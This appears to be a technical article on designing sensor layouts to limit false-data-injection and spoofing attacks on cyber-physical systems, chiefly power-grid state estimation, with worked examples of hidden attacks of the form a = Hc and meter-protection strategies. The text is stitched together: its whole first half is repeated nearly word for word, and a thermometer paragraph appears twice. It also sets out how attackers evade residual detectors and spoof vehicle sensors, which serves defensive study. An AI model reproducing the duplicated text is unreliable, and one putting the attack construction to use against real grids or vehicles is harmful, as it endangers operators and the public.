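# Sensor layout and physics as a defence against adversarial attacks on cyber-physical systems

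## How sensor layout limits an attacker

In a cyber-physical system, computers measure and control a physical process, such as a power grid, a water plant or a self-driving car. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area* (Cardenas, 2021) traces the term to Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation, who coined it in 2006, though feedback control goes back at least to the steam governor of 1788. Computer networks allow the controller to be far from the machine, but they also let an attacker interfere remotely.

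A cyber-physical system acts on its sensor readings, so an attacker who falsifies them can make a working controller open the wrong valve or brake for an obstacle that isn't there. One defence is to design the sensor layout (the number, type, position and orientation of the sensors) with an attacker in mind. Sensors on the same process give related readings, so a false reading has to be consistent with the others to go unnoticed. This can restrict an attacker severely or not at all, depending mostly on which sensors they can reach.

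### The control loop and the ways into it

Sensors measure the process, and an estimator, or in some systems a learned model, uses the readings to estimate its state, such as the voltages across a grid or the objects in front of a car. A controller uses this estimate to choose commands, which actuators such as pumps, valves and brakes carry out. These actions change the process, and the sensors measure it again. Many systems also run a detector that computes the residual, which is the difference between a reading and what the physical model and the other readings predict, and sounds an alarm when the residual grows too large.

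Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, describe the loop with linear equations. Without the noise terms, and with slightly different symbols, they are

$$x[k+1] = A\,x[k] + B\,\big(u[k] + \Gamma_u a_u[k]\big), \qquad \tilde y[k] = C\,x[k] + \Gamma_y a_y[k].$$

Here $x[k]$ is the state at time step $k$, $u[k]$ the commands the controller sends, and $\tilde y[k]$ the readings it receives. The attacker adds $a_u$ to the commands and $a_y$ to the readings. $\Gamma_u$ and $\Gamma_y$ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every channel the attacker controls and a 0 for every other channel. $A$ and $B$ describe the physics of the process, and $C$ describes the sensor layout, with one row per sensor. For a process that does not change over time, engineers usually call $C$ the measurement matrix and write it as $H$.

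An attacker can enter the loop at four places:

- The physical signal. The attacker changes what reaches the sensor, for instance by holding a heater near a thermometer, by putting a printed patch on a road sign, or by spoofing, which means sending a false physical signal such as a radio wave, laser pulse or sound.
- The sensor. Someone moves it, opens it or replaces its firmware, the low-level software which is all that some of these devices run.
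- The data after measurement. In false data injection the sensor works correctly and the attacker changes the number on its way to the controller.
- The actuator. Here the attacker changes the commands, or disturbs the process directly. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, cite an experiment on an irrigation system in which the attackers pumped water out and falsified the level readings to hide it.

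Sensor layout limits spoofing and false data injection in different ways. Geometry constrains spoofing because a laser needs a line of sight, sound fades with distance, and a satellite-navigation spoofer with one antenna transmits from one direction, while the real satellites are spread across many. An attacker with network access can inject false data from another country and write any number into the channel, so the layout limits them only if other readings contradict that number. A result about one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence about the other.

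*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Zacchia Lun, D'Innocenzo and colleagues, 2016) classified 118 studies. More than 90% dealt with attacks on system integrity, and most concerned power grids. Sensors were by far the most common target.

### Hardening the model and shrinking the attack

An adversarial attack on a learned model is a deliberate change to its input, usually small, that makes its output wrong. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla et al., 2020) defines it as a perturbation that changes the model's decision while keeping the input within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original and still looking like a legitimate signal. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can compute such a perturbation by adjusting the input step by step in the direction that most increases the model's error. In a road test reviewed in the paper, researchers altered the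 surface of stop signs and drove towards them from 76 metres away. The accuracy of two classifiers, normally 91% and 95.7%, fell to zero.

The usual answer is to improve model robustness, the model's ability to give the right output on perturbed inputs. Adversarial training does this by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v \in \mathcal S}\; \mathcal L\big(g_v(x),\, y,\, \theta\big)\Big],$$

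that is, by looking for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\mathcal L$ when, for each training input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the attacker applies the worst perturbation $v$ from an allowed set $\mathcal S$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Modas and colleagues reported about 52% accuracy under attack, with accuracy on clean images down to about 80%. Those scores date from 2020 and are no guide to current models. The role of $\mathcal S$ is the same today, though. Whoever trains the model chooses it as a guess at what attackers can do, and the training has no effect on what they can in fact do.

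Layout and physics work on the set. Write $\mathcal F(L,P,R)$ for the feasible perturbations: the changes to the readings that an attacker with resources $R$ can actually produce, given the layout $L$ and the physics $P$. The worst damage from a stealthy attack, one that does not trigger the detector, is then

$$\max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal F(L,P,R)} J_\theta(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(r(a)) \le \tau,$$

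where $J_\theta(a)$ is the damage that perturbation $a$ does to a system with parameters $\theta$, $r(a)$ is the residual it leaves, $D$ is the detector's test and $\tau$ the alarm threshold. Anand and colleagues use a maximisation of this form as their measure of attack impact. The damage can be a wrong water level, an error in an estimated position, or the loss of a classifier.

Robustness training lowers $J_\theta$ without changing the set of perturbations. A better layout removes perturbations from the set or moves them above the alarm threshold. If the new set lies inside the old one, and the system uses the readings as before, the maximum of $J_\theta$ over the set cannot rise. This holds for any model, including one with undiscovered weaknesses, which I think is the main attraction of the approach.

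## How sensor layout limits an attacker

In a cyber-physical system, computers measure and control a physical process, such as a power grid, a water plant or a self-driving car. Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area*, credits Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the term in 2006, though feedback control goes back at least to the steam governor of 1788. Computer networks allow the controller to be far from the machine, but they also let an attacker interfere remotely.

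A cyber-physical system acts on its sensor readings, so an attacker who falsifies them can make a working controller open the wrong valve or brake for an obstacle that isn't there. One defence is to choose the sensor layout, meaning the number, type, position and orientation of the sensors, with an attacker in mind. Sensors on the same process give related readings, so a false reading has to be consistent with the others to go unnoticed. This can restrict an attacker severely or not at all, depending mostly on which sensors they can access.

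### The control loop and the ways into it

Sensors measure the physical process. An estimator, or in some systems a learned model, infers the state of the process from the readings, such as the voltages across a grid or the objects in front of a car. A controller uses this estimate to choose commands, which actuators such as pumps, valves and brakes carry out. The process changes, and the sensors measure it again. Many systems also run a detector that computes the residual, which is the difference between a reading and the value predicted from the physical model and the other readings. The detector sounds an alarm when the residual grows too large.

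Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, describe the loop with linear equations. Without the noise terms, and with slightly different symbols, they are

$$x[k+1] = A\,x[k] + B\,\big(u[k] + \Gamma_u a_u[k]\big), \qquad \tilde y[k] = C\,x[k] + \Gamma_y a_y[k].$$

Here $x[k]$ is the state at time step $k$, $u[k]$ the commands the controller sends, and $\tilde y[k]$ the readings it receives. The attacker adds $a_u$ to the commands and $a_y$ to the readings. $\Gamma_u$ and $\Gamma_y$ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every channel the attacker controls and a 0 for every other. $A$ and $B$ describe the physics of the process, and $C$, which has one row per sensor, describes the layout. For a process that does not change over time, engineers usually call $C$ the measurement matrix and write it as $H$.

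An attacker can enter the loop at four places:

- The physical signal. The attacker changes what reaches the sensor, for instance by holding a heater near a thermometer, by putting a printed patch on a road sign, or by spoofing, which means sending a false physical signal such as a radio wave, laser pulse or sound.
- The sensor. Someone moves it, opens it or replaces its firmware, the low-level software which is all that some of these devices run.
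- The data after measurement. In false data injection the sensor works correctly and the attacker changes the number on its way to the controller.
- The actuator. Here the attacker changes the commands, or disturbs the process directly. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, cite an experiment on an irrigation system in which the attackers pumped water out and falsified the level readings to hide it.

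Sensor layout limits spoofing through geometry. A laser needs a line of sight, sound fades with distance, and a satellite-navigation spoofer with one antenna transmits from one direction, while real satellite signals arrive from many. An attacker who injects false data over the network can be in another country and write any number into the channel, so layout limits them only if other readings contradict the false one. We can therefore infer little about false data injection from a result about spoofing.

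*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Zacchia Lun, D'Innocenzo and colleagues, 2016) classified 118 studies. Sensors were by far the most common target, more than 90% of the studies dealt with system integrity, and most concerned power grids.

### Hardening the model and shrinking the attack

An adversarial attack on a learned model is a deliberate, usually small, change to its input that makes its output wrong. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) define it as a perturbation that changes the model's decision while the perturbed input stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original and remains a legitimate signal. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can compute such a perturbation by repeatedly adjusting the input in the direction that most increases the model's error. In a road test that they review, researchers altered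 the surface of stop signs and drove towards them from 76 metres away. The accuracy of two classifiers, normally 91% and 95.7%, fell to zero.

The usual answer is to improve model robustness, the model's ability to give the right output on perturbed inputs. Adversarial training does this by solving

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{v \in \mathcal S}\; \mathcal L\big(g_v(x),\, y,\, \theta\big)\Big],$$

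that is, by looking for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $\mathcal L$ when, for each training input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the attacker applies the worst perturbation $v$ from an allowed set $\mathcal S$ (the perturbed input is $g_v(x)$). On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Modas and colleagues reported about 52% accuracy under attack, with accuracy on clean images down to about 80%. Those scores date from 2020 and are no guide to current models. The role of $\mathcal S$ is the same today, though. Whoever trains the model chooses it as a guess at what attackers can do, and the training has no effect on what they can in fact do.

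Layout and physics work on the set itself. Write $\mathcal F(L,P,R)$ for the feasible perturbations: the changes to the readings that an attacker with resources $R$ can actually produce, given the layout $L$ and the physics $P$. The worst damage from a stealthy attack, one that does not trigger the detector, is then

$$\max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal F(L,P,R)} J_\theta(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(r(a)) \le \tau,$$

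where $J_\theta(a)$ is the damage that perturbation $a$ does to a system with parameters $\theta$, $r(a)$ is the residual it leaves, $D$ is the detector's test and $\tau$ the alarm threshold. Anand and colleagues use a maximisation of this form as their measure of attack impact. The damage can be a wrong water level, an error in an estimated position, or the loss of a classifier.

Robustness training lowers $J_\theta$ but does not change the set of perturbations available to the attacker. A better sensor layout removes perturbations from that set or pushes them over the alarm threshold. If the new set lies inside the old one and the system uses its readings as before, the maximum of $J_\theta$ cannot rise. The main attraction of this approach is that this holds for any model, including one with undiscovered weaknesses. However, a new sensor also adds a channel that an attacker may be able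 to reach, so the new set may not lie inside the old one.

### Two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers measure the same temperature. The system averages their readings and sounds an alarm if they differ by more than 0.5 °C. This example ignores noise for now, so a thermometer that hasn't been tampered with shows the exact temperature.

Suppose a system averages the readings of two thermometers that normally agree, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than 0.5 °C. An attacker who controls one thermometer can add an error $a$ to its reading. The readings then differ by $|a|$, so the alarm stays silent only while $|a| \le 0.5$ °C. The average shifts by $a/2$, so an undetected attacker can move it by at most 0.25 °C. An attacker who controls both thermometers can add the same $a$ to each. The readings still agree, so the alarm stays silent however large $a$ is, and the average shifts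 by $a$.

Real thermometers' readings differ slightly, so the bound has to allow for measurement error. While the alarm is silent, the average is within 0.25 °C of the uncompromised thermometer's reading, so the error in the average is at most 0.25 °C plus that thermometer's own error.

Suppose $k$ of $N$ thermometers are under attack and an alarm sounds whenever any two differ by more than $\tau$. If the readings are noise-free, the attacker can move the average by at most $k\tau/N$ without triggering the alarm, as long as at least one thermometer is not under attack. For ten thermometers and the same threshold, an attacker who controls one can move the average by 0.05 °C, one who controls nine can move it by 0.45 °C, and one who controls all ten can move it by any amount. Redundancy protects less well against attackers than against breakdowns, because two thermometers will rarely fail by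 the same amount in the same direction at the same moment, but an attacker can make them do so. As Cardenas points out, engineers' traditional safeguards generally assume independent, non-malicious failures, and an attacker can feed a power grid false data that matches a plausible state of the grid.

Adding a sensor can make a system more vulnerable. Suppose an exposed thermometer is added next to a protected sensor, whose readings the attacker cannot change. If the system averages the two, the error the attacker can cause rises from zero to 0.25 °C. If the system uses the exposed thermometer only to check the protected sensor, the error stays at zero, but the attacker can set off the alarm at will.

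Sensor position also matters because a heater between two adjacent thermometers warms both, which amounts to controlling both. Moving the thermometers apart makes this attack harder, but two corners of a room can differ by 1 °C on an ordinary day. The operator would then have to raise the threshold to at least 1 °C, which doubles the limit for an attacker with one thermometer to 0.5 °C.

A simulation by Anand and colleagues shows how a badly placed sensor can miss an attack. In a network of seven water tanks, the operator measures the level in tank 1 but cares about the level in tank 6. The supply line sends a tenth of its flow to tank 1 and nine tenths to tank 2, which feeds tank 6. By adding an oscillating signal to the supply commands, an attacker drives the level in tank 6 far from its target without triggering the detector on tank 1.

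Sensors of different types can also check each other if the quantities they measure are physically related. The same review gives the example of a DC motor, whose speed limits the torque it can deliver. An attacker who falsifies only the speed reading risks reporting a combination of speed and torque that the motor could not produce, and so has to falsify the torque reading too. This check is looser than the one between two thermometers because each speed sets only a maximum torque. Any false speed whose maximum is above the measured torque would still pass.

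### Impossible, detectable or costlier

A layout can affect an attack in three ways, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Sensor layout can make an attack impossible. If a system has three thermometers instead of two and uses the middle reading, an attacker who controls one of them cannot change the output when there is no noise. The other two readings agree, so the middle reading always equals theirs. The defence works without anyone detecting the attack or responding to it.

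Sensor layout can make an attack detectable. With two thermometers, the attacker can still shift the average by 5 °C, but the alarm will sound. Whether that helps depends on how fast someone reacts and whether they know what to do, since a disagreement between two thermometers does not reveal which one is false. Anand and colleagues note that a lower alarm threshold reduces the damage a hidden attack can do but produces more false alarms.

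Sensor layout can also make an attack harder. The review measures this by the smallest number of channels an attacker must corrupt to stay hidden. For attacks on the generators of a 14-bus test grid, this number ranges from 2 for the most exposed generator to 6 for the least exposed. Adding sensors can raise it even if the new sensors are unprotected. The review treats a high number as a sign that an attack is unlikely, which is reasonable as long as each channel takes separate effort to corrupt. The number is of very little use if one stolen password gives access to all the channels.

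### What a claim assumes about the attacker

Any claim such as "this layout limits the attacker to 0.25 °C" depends on assumptions about which sensors the attacker can reach, what they know, where they are and when they act.

The defence depends mainly on the assumption that an attacker can reach only some of the sensors. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a review, describes this as the only practical assumption behind secure state estimation, the recovery of a system's true state from partly falsified readings. It justifies the assumption on the grounds that the sensors are spread over a large area and the attacker has limited resources. *ConAML* (2020), which adapts adversarial machine learning to cyber-physical systems, likewise assumes that the attacker can change some readings but can neither see nor change the rest. Wide spacing does much less to limit an attacker on a network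 that all the sensors share than one with a heater, and a coordinated attack on every relevant reading can remove the constraint. Teixeira and colleagues also distinguish the channels an attacker can read from those the attacker can change, which matters because some attacks need both kinds of access.

Most of the theory assumes the worst case about what the attacker knows. Anand and colleagues give the attacker a full model of the plant, the controller and the detector, including the threshold. Such an attacker is called adaptive, meaning that they know the defence and design the attack around it. Real attackers know less, but keeping the physics secret gives little protection. In *ConAML*, the attacker estimates the linear relations among the compromised sensors by watching their readings, and rough estimates are good enough because detectors have to tolerate some noise. In a replay attack,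 the attacker needs no model of the plant to produce false data, because they record normal readings and play them back while disturbing the process. Teixeira and colleagues add that a replay attack may be detected if it covers only some of the channels, since the old readings can conflict with the fresh ones.

An attacker's position can limit a physical attack. Modas and colleagues review one attempt to blind a car's camera with light, which worked only from 50 to 200 centimetres away. Such ranges depend on the particular device, and a stronger lamp or better optics may extend them.

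Timing can hinder an attacker, but how much depends on the attacker's equipment. An ultrasonic parking sensor measures distance from the first echo it receives, so a false echo has to arrive after the outgoing pulse ends and before the first real echo. In work that Modas and colleagues describe, a simple spoofer that fired every few milliseconds could create phantom obstacles only at distances closer than the spoofer itself. A second spoofer, used against the same sensor on the same car, listened to the sensor, cancelled the real echoes and then sent its own. It could place a phantom at any distance within the sensor's range.

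An attacker can also benefit from adding an error gradually. Teixeira and colleagues study one who brings the error in the data towards a constant $a_\infty$ by the rule $a_{k+1} = \beta a_k + (1-\beta)a_\infty$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.99$, each step closes one hundredth of the remaining gap. A sudden jump might trigger the alarm while the detector's estimate catches up. A slow enough approach can avoid this, and then only the final residual limits the size of the error. In the thermometer example that limit is the same 0.5 °C on a single reading, and adding a check for sudden changes would not lower it.

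## Which false meter readings a power grid's physics permits

Meters across a power grid send readings to a control centre, where a program uses them to work out the state of the whole network. Engineers call this state estimation. A grid usually has more meters than unknowns, so the readings have to agree with one another, as the two thermometers' readings did. The rule for agreement is more complicated than "both show the same number", but an attacker who knows it can calculate which false readings will pass.

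### How a control centre checks its readings

A grid consists of buses, which are the points where generators, consumers and lines connect, and the lines between them. The voltage at each bus oscillates, and power flows from a bus whose oscillation is ahead to one whose oscillation lags. The voltage angle $\theta$ measures how far ahead a bus is. In the DC model, a linear approximation that describes alternating-current grids despite its name, the flow from bus $i$ to bus $j$ is

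$$f_{ij} = b_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j).$$

The line's susceptance $b_{ij}$ determines how much power flows for a given difference in angle. The flow depends only on this difference, so the operator sets the angle of one reference bus to zero. A grid with $N$ buses then has $n = N-1$ unknown angles.

With the unknown angles in a vector $x$ and the $m$ meter readings in a vector $z$, the model is

$$z = Hx + e,$$

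where $e$ is the measurement error. The entries in each meter's row of the measurement matrix $H$ depend on where the meter is and on the susceptances of the lines around it. The control centre estimates the state by weighted least squares:

$$\hat x = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz.$$

$W$ is a diagonal matrix that gives accurate meters more weight. The formula works only if $H$ has rank $n$, meaning that every change of state alters at least one reading.

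The control centre checks for bad data by comparing the length of the residual, $\|z - H\hat x\|$, with an alarm threshold $\tau$. If the meter errors are normally distributed and each residual is scaled by its meter's accuracy, the squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-n$ degrees of freedom, so the operator can choose $\tau$ to give a particular rate of false alarms. After an alarm, the control centre usually discards the reading with the largest normalised residual and estimates again. This works poorly when several bad readings are consistent with each other. Power engineers developed other methods for that case, but those methods also begin by testing the length of the residual.

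### Why some false readings leave no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to get past that test. Suppose the attacker picks any vector $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat x_{\text{bad}} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat x + c,$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x.$$

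The attack leaves the residual unchanged, including its noise, so neither a lower threshold nor a better test on the same residual helps detect it, however large the attacker makes $c$. The false readings are the ones the grid would have produced if its state had been $x + c$, so the attack can't be detected from one set of readings.

An attacker who can change only some of the meters needs a vector $Hc$ that is zero at all the others. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011), a longer journal version, gives a test for whether one exists. Let $B = H(H^TH)^{-1}H^T - I$. Then $a = Hc$ for some $c$ exactly when $Ba = 0$. Let $B'$ be the columns of $B$ for the attacker's $k$ meters. A hidden attack exists exactly when the rank of $B'$ is less than $k$. Since $B$ has rank $m-n$, an attacker with more than $m-n$ meters can find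 a hidden attack whichever meters they hold.

### A grid with three buses

Take three buses with a line between each pair, all with susceptance 1. Bus 1 is the reference, so the state is $x = (\theta_2, \theta_3)$. Meters read the flows from bus 1 to bus 2, from bus 1 to bus 3 and from bus 2 to bus 3:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If $\theta_2 = -0.1$ and $\theta_3 = -0.3$, the readings are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2. The first and third always add up to the second, because both routes from bus 1 to bus 3 span the same difference in angle. This is the only constraint on the three readings.

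If an attacker raises only the first reading, from 0.1 to 0.2, the readings no longer add up. With equally accurate meters, least squares spreads the discrepancy of 0.1 evenly, leaving each meter with a residual of about 0.033 in magnitude. The operator can tell that something is wrong but not which reading is false.

To hide the change, the attacker has to falsify another meter's reading. They can lower the third reading to 0.1, since $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$, or raise the second to 0.4. If they lower the third, $c = (-0.1, 0)$, and the operator believes the angle at bus 2 is $-0.2$.

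A new meter could measure the net power that bus 2 injects into the grid. Its row is $(2, -1)$, and its true reading is 0.1, the outflow to bus 3 minus the inflow from bus 1. An attacker who has set the first and third flows to 0.2 and 0.1 must also change this reading to $-0.1$, so that bus 2 appears to consume power instead of supplying it. To leave the new meter alone, they would have to change all three flows, to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Either way, falsifying the first flow now requires changing three meter readings.

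For every meter the attacker leaves alone, that meter's row times $c$ must be zero. The state has two unknowns, and no two of the four rows are multiples of each other, so two untouched meters force $c = 0$. An attack with nonzero $c$ therefore has to change at least three of the four meters.

Protecting the first two flow meters therefore blocks every attack of this kind. Their rows give $-c_1 = 0$ and $-c_2 = 0$, so $c = 0$ and the attack changes no reading.

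### Standard test grids

Liu and colleagues simulated their attack on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses, using the DC model. The meters read the net injection at every bus and the flow on every line, with one flow reading at each end of the line. An attacker who could choose which meters to compromise needed only four, whatever the size of the grid:

| Grid | Unknown angles ($n$) | Readings ($m$) | Meters that always suffice ($m-n+1$) | Meters needed at the weakest point |
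|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-bus | 8 | 27 | 20 | 4 |
| 14-bus | 13 | 54 | 42 | 4 |
| 30-bus | 29 | 112 | 84 | 4 |
| 118-bus | 117 | 490 | 374 | 4 |
| 300-bus | 299 | 1,122 | 824 | 4 |

The number is the same each time because each meter depends only on the buses next to it. To shift the estimated angle of a bus connected to the grid by a single line, an attacker needs to change only the flow readings at both ends of that line and the injection readings at the two buses it connects. With this metering, no hidden attack can use fewer than four meters. Any false state changes the flow on at least one line, which has two meters, and at least two injections, because injections in the DC model must sum to zero.

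To falsify the angle of one bus and no other, an attacker must alter $3d + 1$ meters, where $d$ is the number of neighbours the bus has lines to: two for each line, one at each neighbour and one at the bus itself. A bus with three neighbours takes ten. This fits the simulations, in which the median number of meters needed to falsify one chosen angle and nothing else was at most ten in every grid. Adding meters elsewhere in the grid wouldn't raise the number needed for that bus.

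An attacker limited to whatever meters they can reach is much worse off. Liu and colleagues gave the attacker random sets of meters and checked whether any hidden attack existed. With 30% of the meters, the attacker succeeded in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid but only about 10% on the 118-bus grid. Success became almost certain at 40% of the meters on the larger grid and 60% on the smaller one. Falsifying one particular angle was harder and took about 70% of the meters on either grid to succeed in more than 60% of trials.

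The attacks are therefore easy for someone who can choose which meters to compromise and hard for someone who can't. An average over random sets of meters is a poor guide to how easy they are for an attacker who can choose.

### The security index

The security index of a meter is the smallest number of meters that an attacker must change to falsify that meter without affecting the residual. For meter $i$, with row $H_i$, it is

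$$\alpha_i = \min_c \|Hc\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad H_i c = 1.$$

$\|Hc\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $Hc$, and therefore the number of meters the attacker changes. The constraint requires meter $i$ to be one of them, and the value 1 is arbitrary because the attacker can scale $c$. In the three-bus grid, every meter has an index of 2 without the injection meter and 3 with it. Liu and colleagues credit Sandberg and co-authors (2010) with introducing indices of this kind. An operator can use these indices to find the weakest points of a layout and compare places for a new meter.

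Computing the index exactly is difficult. The obvious method is to try every subset of meters, but even the 9-bus grid has $2^{27}$ subsets, about 134 million. Anand and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently as the grid grows. An upper bound is easy to compute, and under some conditions it gives the exact value.

Another approach replaces the count with the sum of absolute values, $\|Hc\|_1$, which turns the problem into a linear programme that computers solve quickly. For the first meter of the three-bus grid with its injection meter, the constraint gives $c_1 = -1$, and the sum to minimise is

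$$1 + |c_2| + |1 + c_2| + |2 + c_2|.$$

The minimum is at $c_2 = -1$, where the false data are $(1, 1, 0, -1)$. Three entries are nonzero, so the shortcut finds the right index here. In general it can return an attack that uses more meters than necessary.

The difficulty of solving the problem exactly doesn't protect the grid, because an attacker only needs a good solution. Liu and colleagues used an approximate method on a desktop computer from the 2000s and found attacks on any single angle of the 300-bus grid in under 2.6 seconds, each using at most 27 meters. The attacker in this test could let the other angles change too.

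The index also ignores the size of the changes, so Anand and colleagues describe a companion measure, the least total change that hides a given false reading, which a linear programme can compute. Another variant covers attackers who block some readings and falsify others. A third counts the sensors an attacker must corrupt before the operator reschedules the generators, which is closer to actual harm. The index is also less informative when an attacker can reach several meters at one site. For example, the four meters around a bus with one line are at only two buses.

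### Choosing which meters to protect

If $H_P$ contains the rows of the protected meters, a hidden attack must satisfy $H_P c = 0$. When $H_P$ has rank $n$, the only solution is $c = 0$. When its rank is lower, some nonzero $c$ leaves every protected reading unchanged, and $Hc$ is then a hidden attack on the unprotected meters. Protecting a set of meters therefore blocks these attacks exactly when those meters could determine the state by themselves, as Bobba and co-authors established in 2010.

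The condition requires at least $n$ protected meters, one for each unknown angle. On the test grids, the minimum is 8 of 27, 117 of 490 and 299 of 1,122, or roughly a quarter of all meters. One way to choose them is to find a set of lines that connects all the buses without forming a loop, and protect one flow meter on each line. In the three-bus grid, the lines from bus 1 to the other two buses form such a set.

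The operator can easily find a complete set by going through the meters from cheapest to most expensive to protect and accepting each one whose row is not a linear combination of the rows already accepted. The set is complete once it has $n$ meters, and by a standard result about bases of vectors, no complete set costs less to protect.

Choosing which meters to protect is harder when the operator can protect fewer than $n$. Some hidden attack will then remain, and the operator can only try to increase the number of meters it requires. In 2011, Kim and Poor proposed greedy selection, which adds protection in steps and takes the option that helps most at each one. This method can miss protections that help only in combination. In the three-bus grid with four meters, protecting any one meter still leaves an attack on the other three, so a rule that looks only at the size of the smallest attack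 measures no benefit from the first step, even though the second step blocks every hidden attack.

An attacker can still distort the estimate after these attacks are blocked, because the residual test tolerates some error. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker with no hidden attack of the form $a = Hc$ can use this tolerance to cause a bounded estimation error, whereas the error from a hidden attack is unlimited. For example, suppose the three-bus grid has three equally accurate flow meters, the first two are protected, and the threshold gives 5% false alarms. If the true readings happen to contain no noise, an attacker can change the third reading by up to 3.4 standard deviations of the meter's error, which moves the estimated flow on that line by two thirds of that amount. The operator can reduce this shift by giving the protected meters more weight in the estimate.

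An operator can add phasor measurement units instead of protecting existing meters. A unit directly measures the voltage angle at a bus and can also measure the currents on the lines leaving it, so one unit can replace several protected meters. In the three-bus grid, a single protected unit at bus 1 determines the whole state by measuring the voltage angle there and the currents on the lines to the other two buses.

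Engineers have traditionally placed as few of these units as they need to determine the grid's state. Elnour, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection*, point out that attackers can still exploit a grid whose state is fully determined. As the derivation above shows, this is because a hidden attack gives the control centre a complete and consistent but false estimate. The paper describes two greedy placement schemes that take attackers into account. One puts units where they protect the most vulnerable measurements, and the other covers the vulnerable buses first and then adds units until the state is determined.

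### Placing sensors for a learned detector

Elnour and colleagues design the sensor layout and a learned attack detector together. The detector is a graph transformer, a neural network that treats the grid as a graph and learns which buses to compare. It takes six quantities from each bus: the size and angle of the voltage, the size and angle of the current, the active power (which does useful work) and the reactive power (which flows back and forth). During training, a penalty discourages outputs that break the physical relation between these quantities. For active power the relation is $P = VI\cos(\theta - \delta)$, where $\theta$ and $\delta$ are the angles of the voltage and current. The paper also prints a cosine for reactive power, presumably a misprint, since the standard relation has a sine.

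A genetic algorithm searches for the layout by repeatedly mutating and recombining candidates and keeping the best. It favours layouts with few sensors and a low detector error. It also favours those in which the sensors form a connected network and each bus has at least two sensors at or next to it. The number of new sensors is at most 30% of the number of buses, and they supplement meters that already determine the state.

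The tests covered seven grids with 14 to 200 buses. The detector was trained on readings scaled by a small factor and readings shifted by random amounts. The test set contained a different kind of attack, load redistribution, which moves apparent demand between buses while keeping the total the same. Averaged across the results for individual grids, the detector caught 86.5% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.23% of normal samples. The paper's abstract gives the false alarm rate as 0.3%, and another passage gives it as 2%. The best of seven rival detectors, a simpler graph network called GraphSAGE, caught 83.3% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 0.33%.

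The headline improvement of 73 percentage points in detection rate is the difference between the new detector, which caught 82.3% of attacks on the 118-bus grid, and a plain graph transformer, which caught 9.3%. GraphSAGE caught 81.4% on the same grid.

The choice of layout had a smaller and less consistent effect. Compared with the existing meters, the optimised sensors raised the detection rate by 5.4% to 7.3% on both 30-bus grids and the 118-bus grid. Detection improved only marginally on the 57-bus and 200-bus grids and was slightly worse on the 14-bus and 39-bus grids. Elnour and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the existing meters on some grids already provided most of the information the detector could use.

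The new layout still did better than two other placement methods. One puts the same number of sensors on the buses it ranks as most important. The other, by Yildiz and Abur, is a weaker comparison because it used far fewer sensors, with two on the 57-bus grid against 17 in the new layout. When sensors failed at random, the new layout's average accuracy was 4.8% higher than with the existing meters alone, and the other two methods each gained 3%. Random failures are a much easier test than an attacker who picks which sensors to disable.

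The new sensors also reduced the average error of ordinary state estimation by 61% to 98%. This is useful, but more good measurements improve an estimate with or without an attack.

We can learn little from these results about attacks of the form $a = Hc$. According to the paper, the attacks it tested left large mismatches in the power equations, and the physics penalty helps the detector learn those mismatches. An attacker who computes a complete false state would leave no mismatches. The penalty also compares only quantities at the same bus, so an attacker who controls all six at a bus can keep them consistent. The tests included no attacks designed to evade the detector, and Elnour and colleagues leave training against more sophisticated attacks to future work.

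A learned detector could still flag a false state as unusual, for example because demand at one bus is far higher than normal for that hour. This statistical evidence doesn't guarantee detection, whereas a complete set of protected meters rules out the attack whether or not the false state looks unusual.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The derivation uses the linear DC model, but the real relation between state and readings, $z = h(x) + e$, is nonlinear. Suppose the flows in the three-bus grid follow the sine of the angle difference, as they do in a more accurate model. An attacker who uses the linear model adds $\delta$ to the first flow and subtracts it from the third. At $\delta = 0.1$, the angle differences implied by the three readings disagree by less than 0.0001 radians, which is below any realistic detection threshold. At $\delta = 0.4$, they disagree by about 0.02 radians. The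 nonlinearity therefore makes large attacks easier to detect than small ones.

Using the nonlinear model does not stop an attacker who uses it too. If they add $a = h(\hat x + c) - h(\hat x)$ to the readings, the state $\hat x + c$ fits the false readings exactly as well as $\hat x$ fitted the true ones. This attack takes more information than the linear one, which needed only $H$, because the attacker must know the present state around the meters they change. Liu and colleagues accept that attacks built on the DC model may have limited effect on large grids. They also cite work by Sandberg and co-authors on the nonlinear model, in which an attacker falsifies one flow measurement without setting off an alarm and needs to know less about the grid than in Liu and colleagues' targeted attacks.

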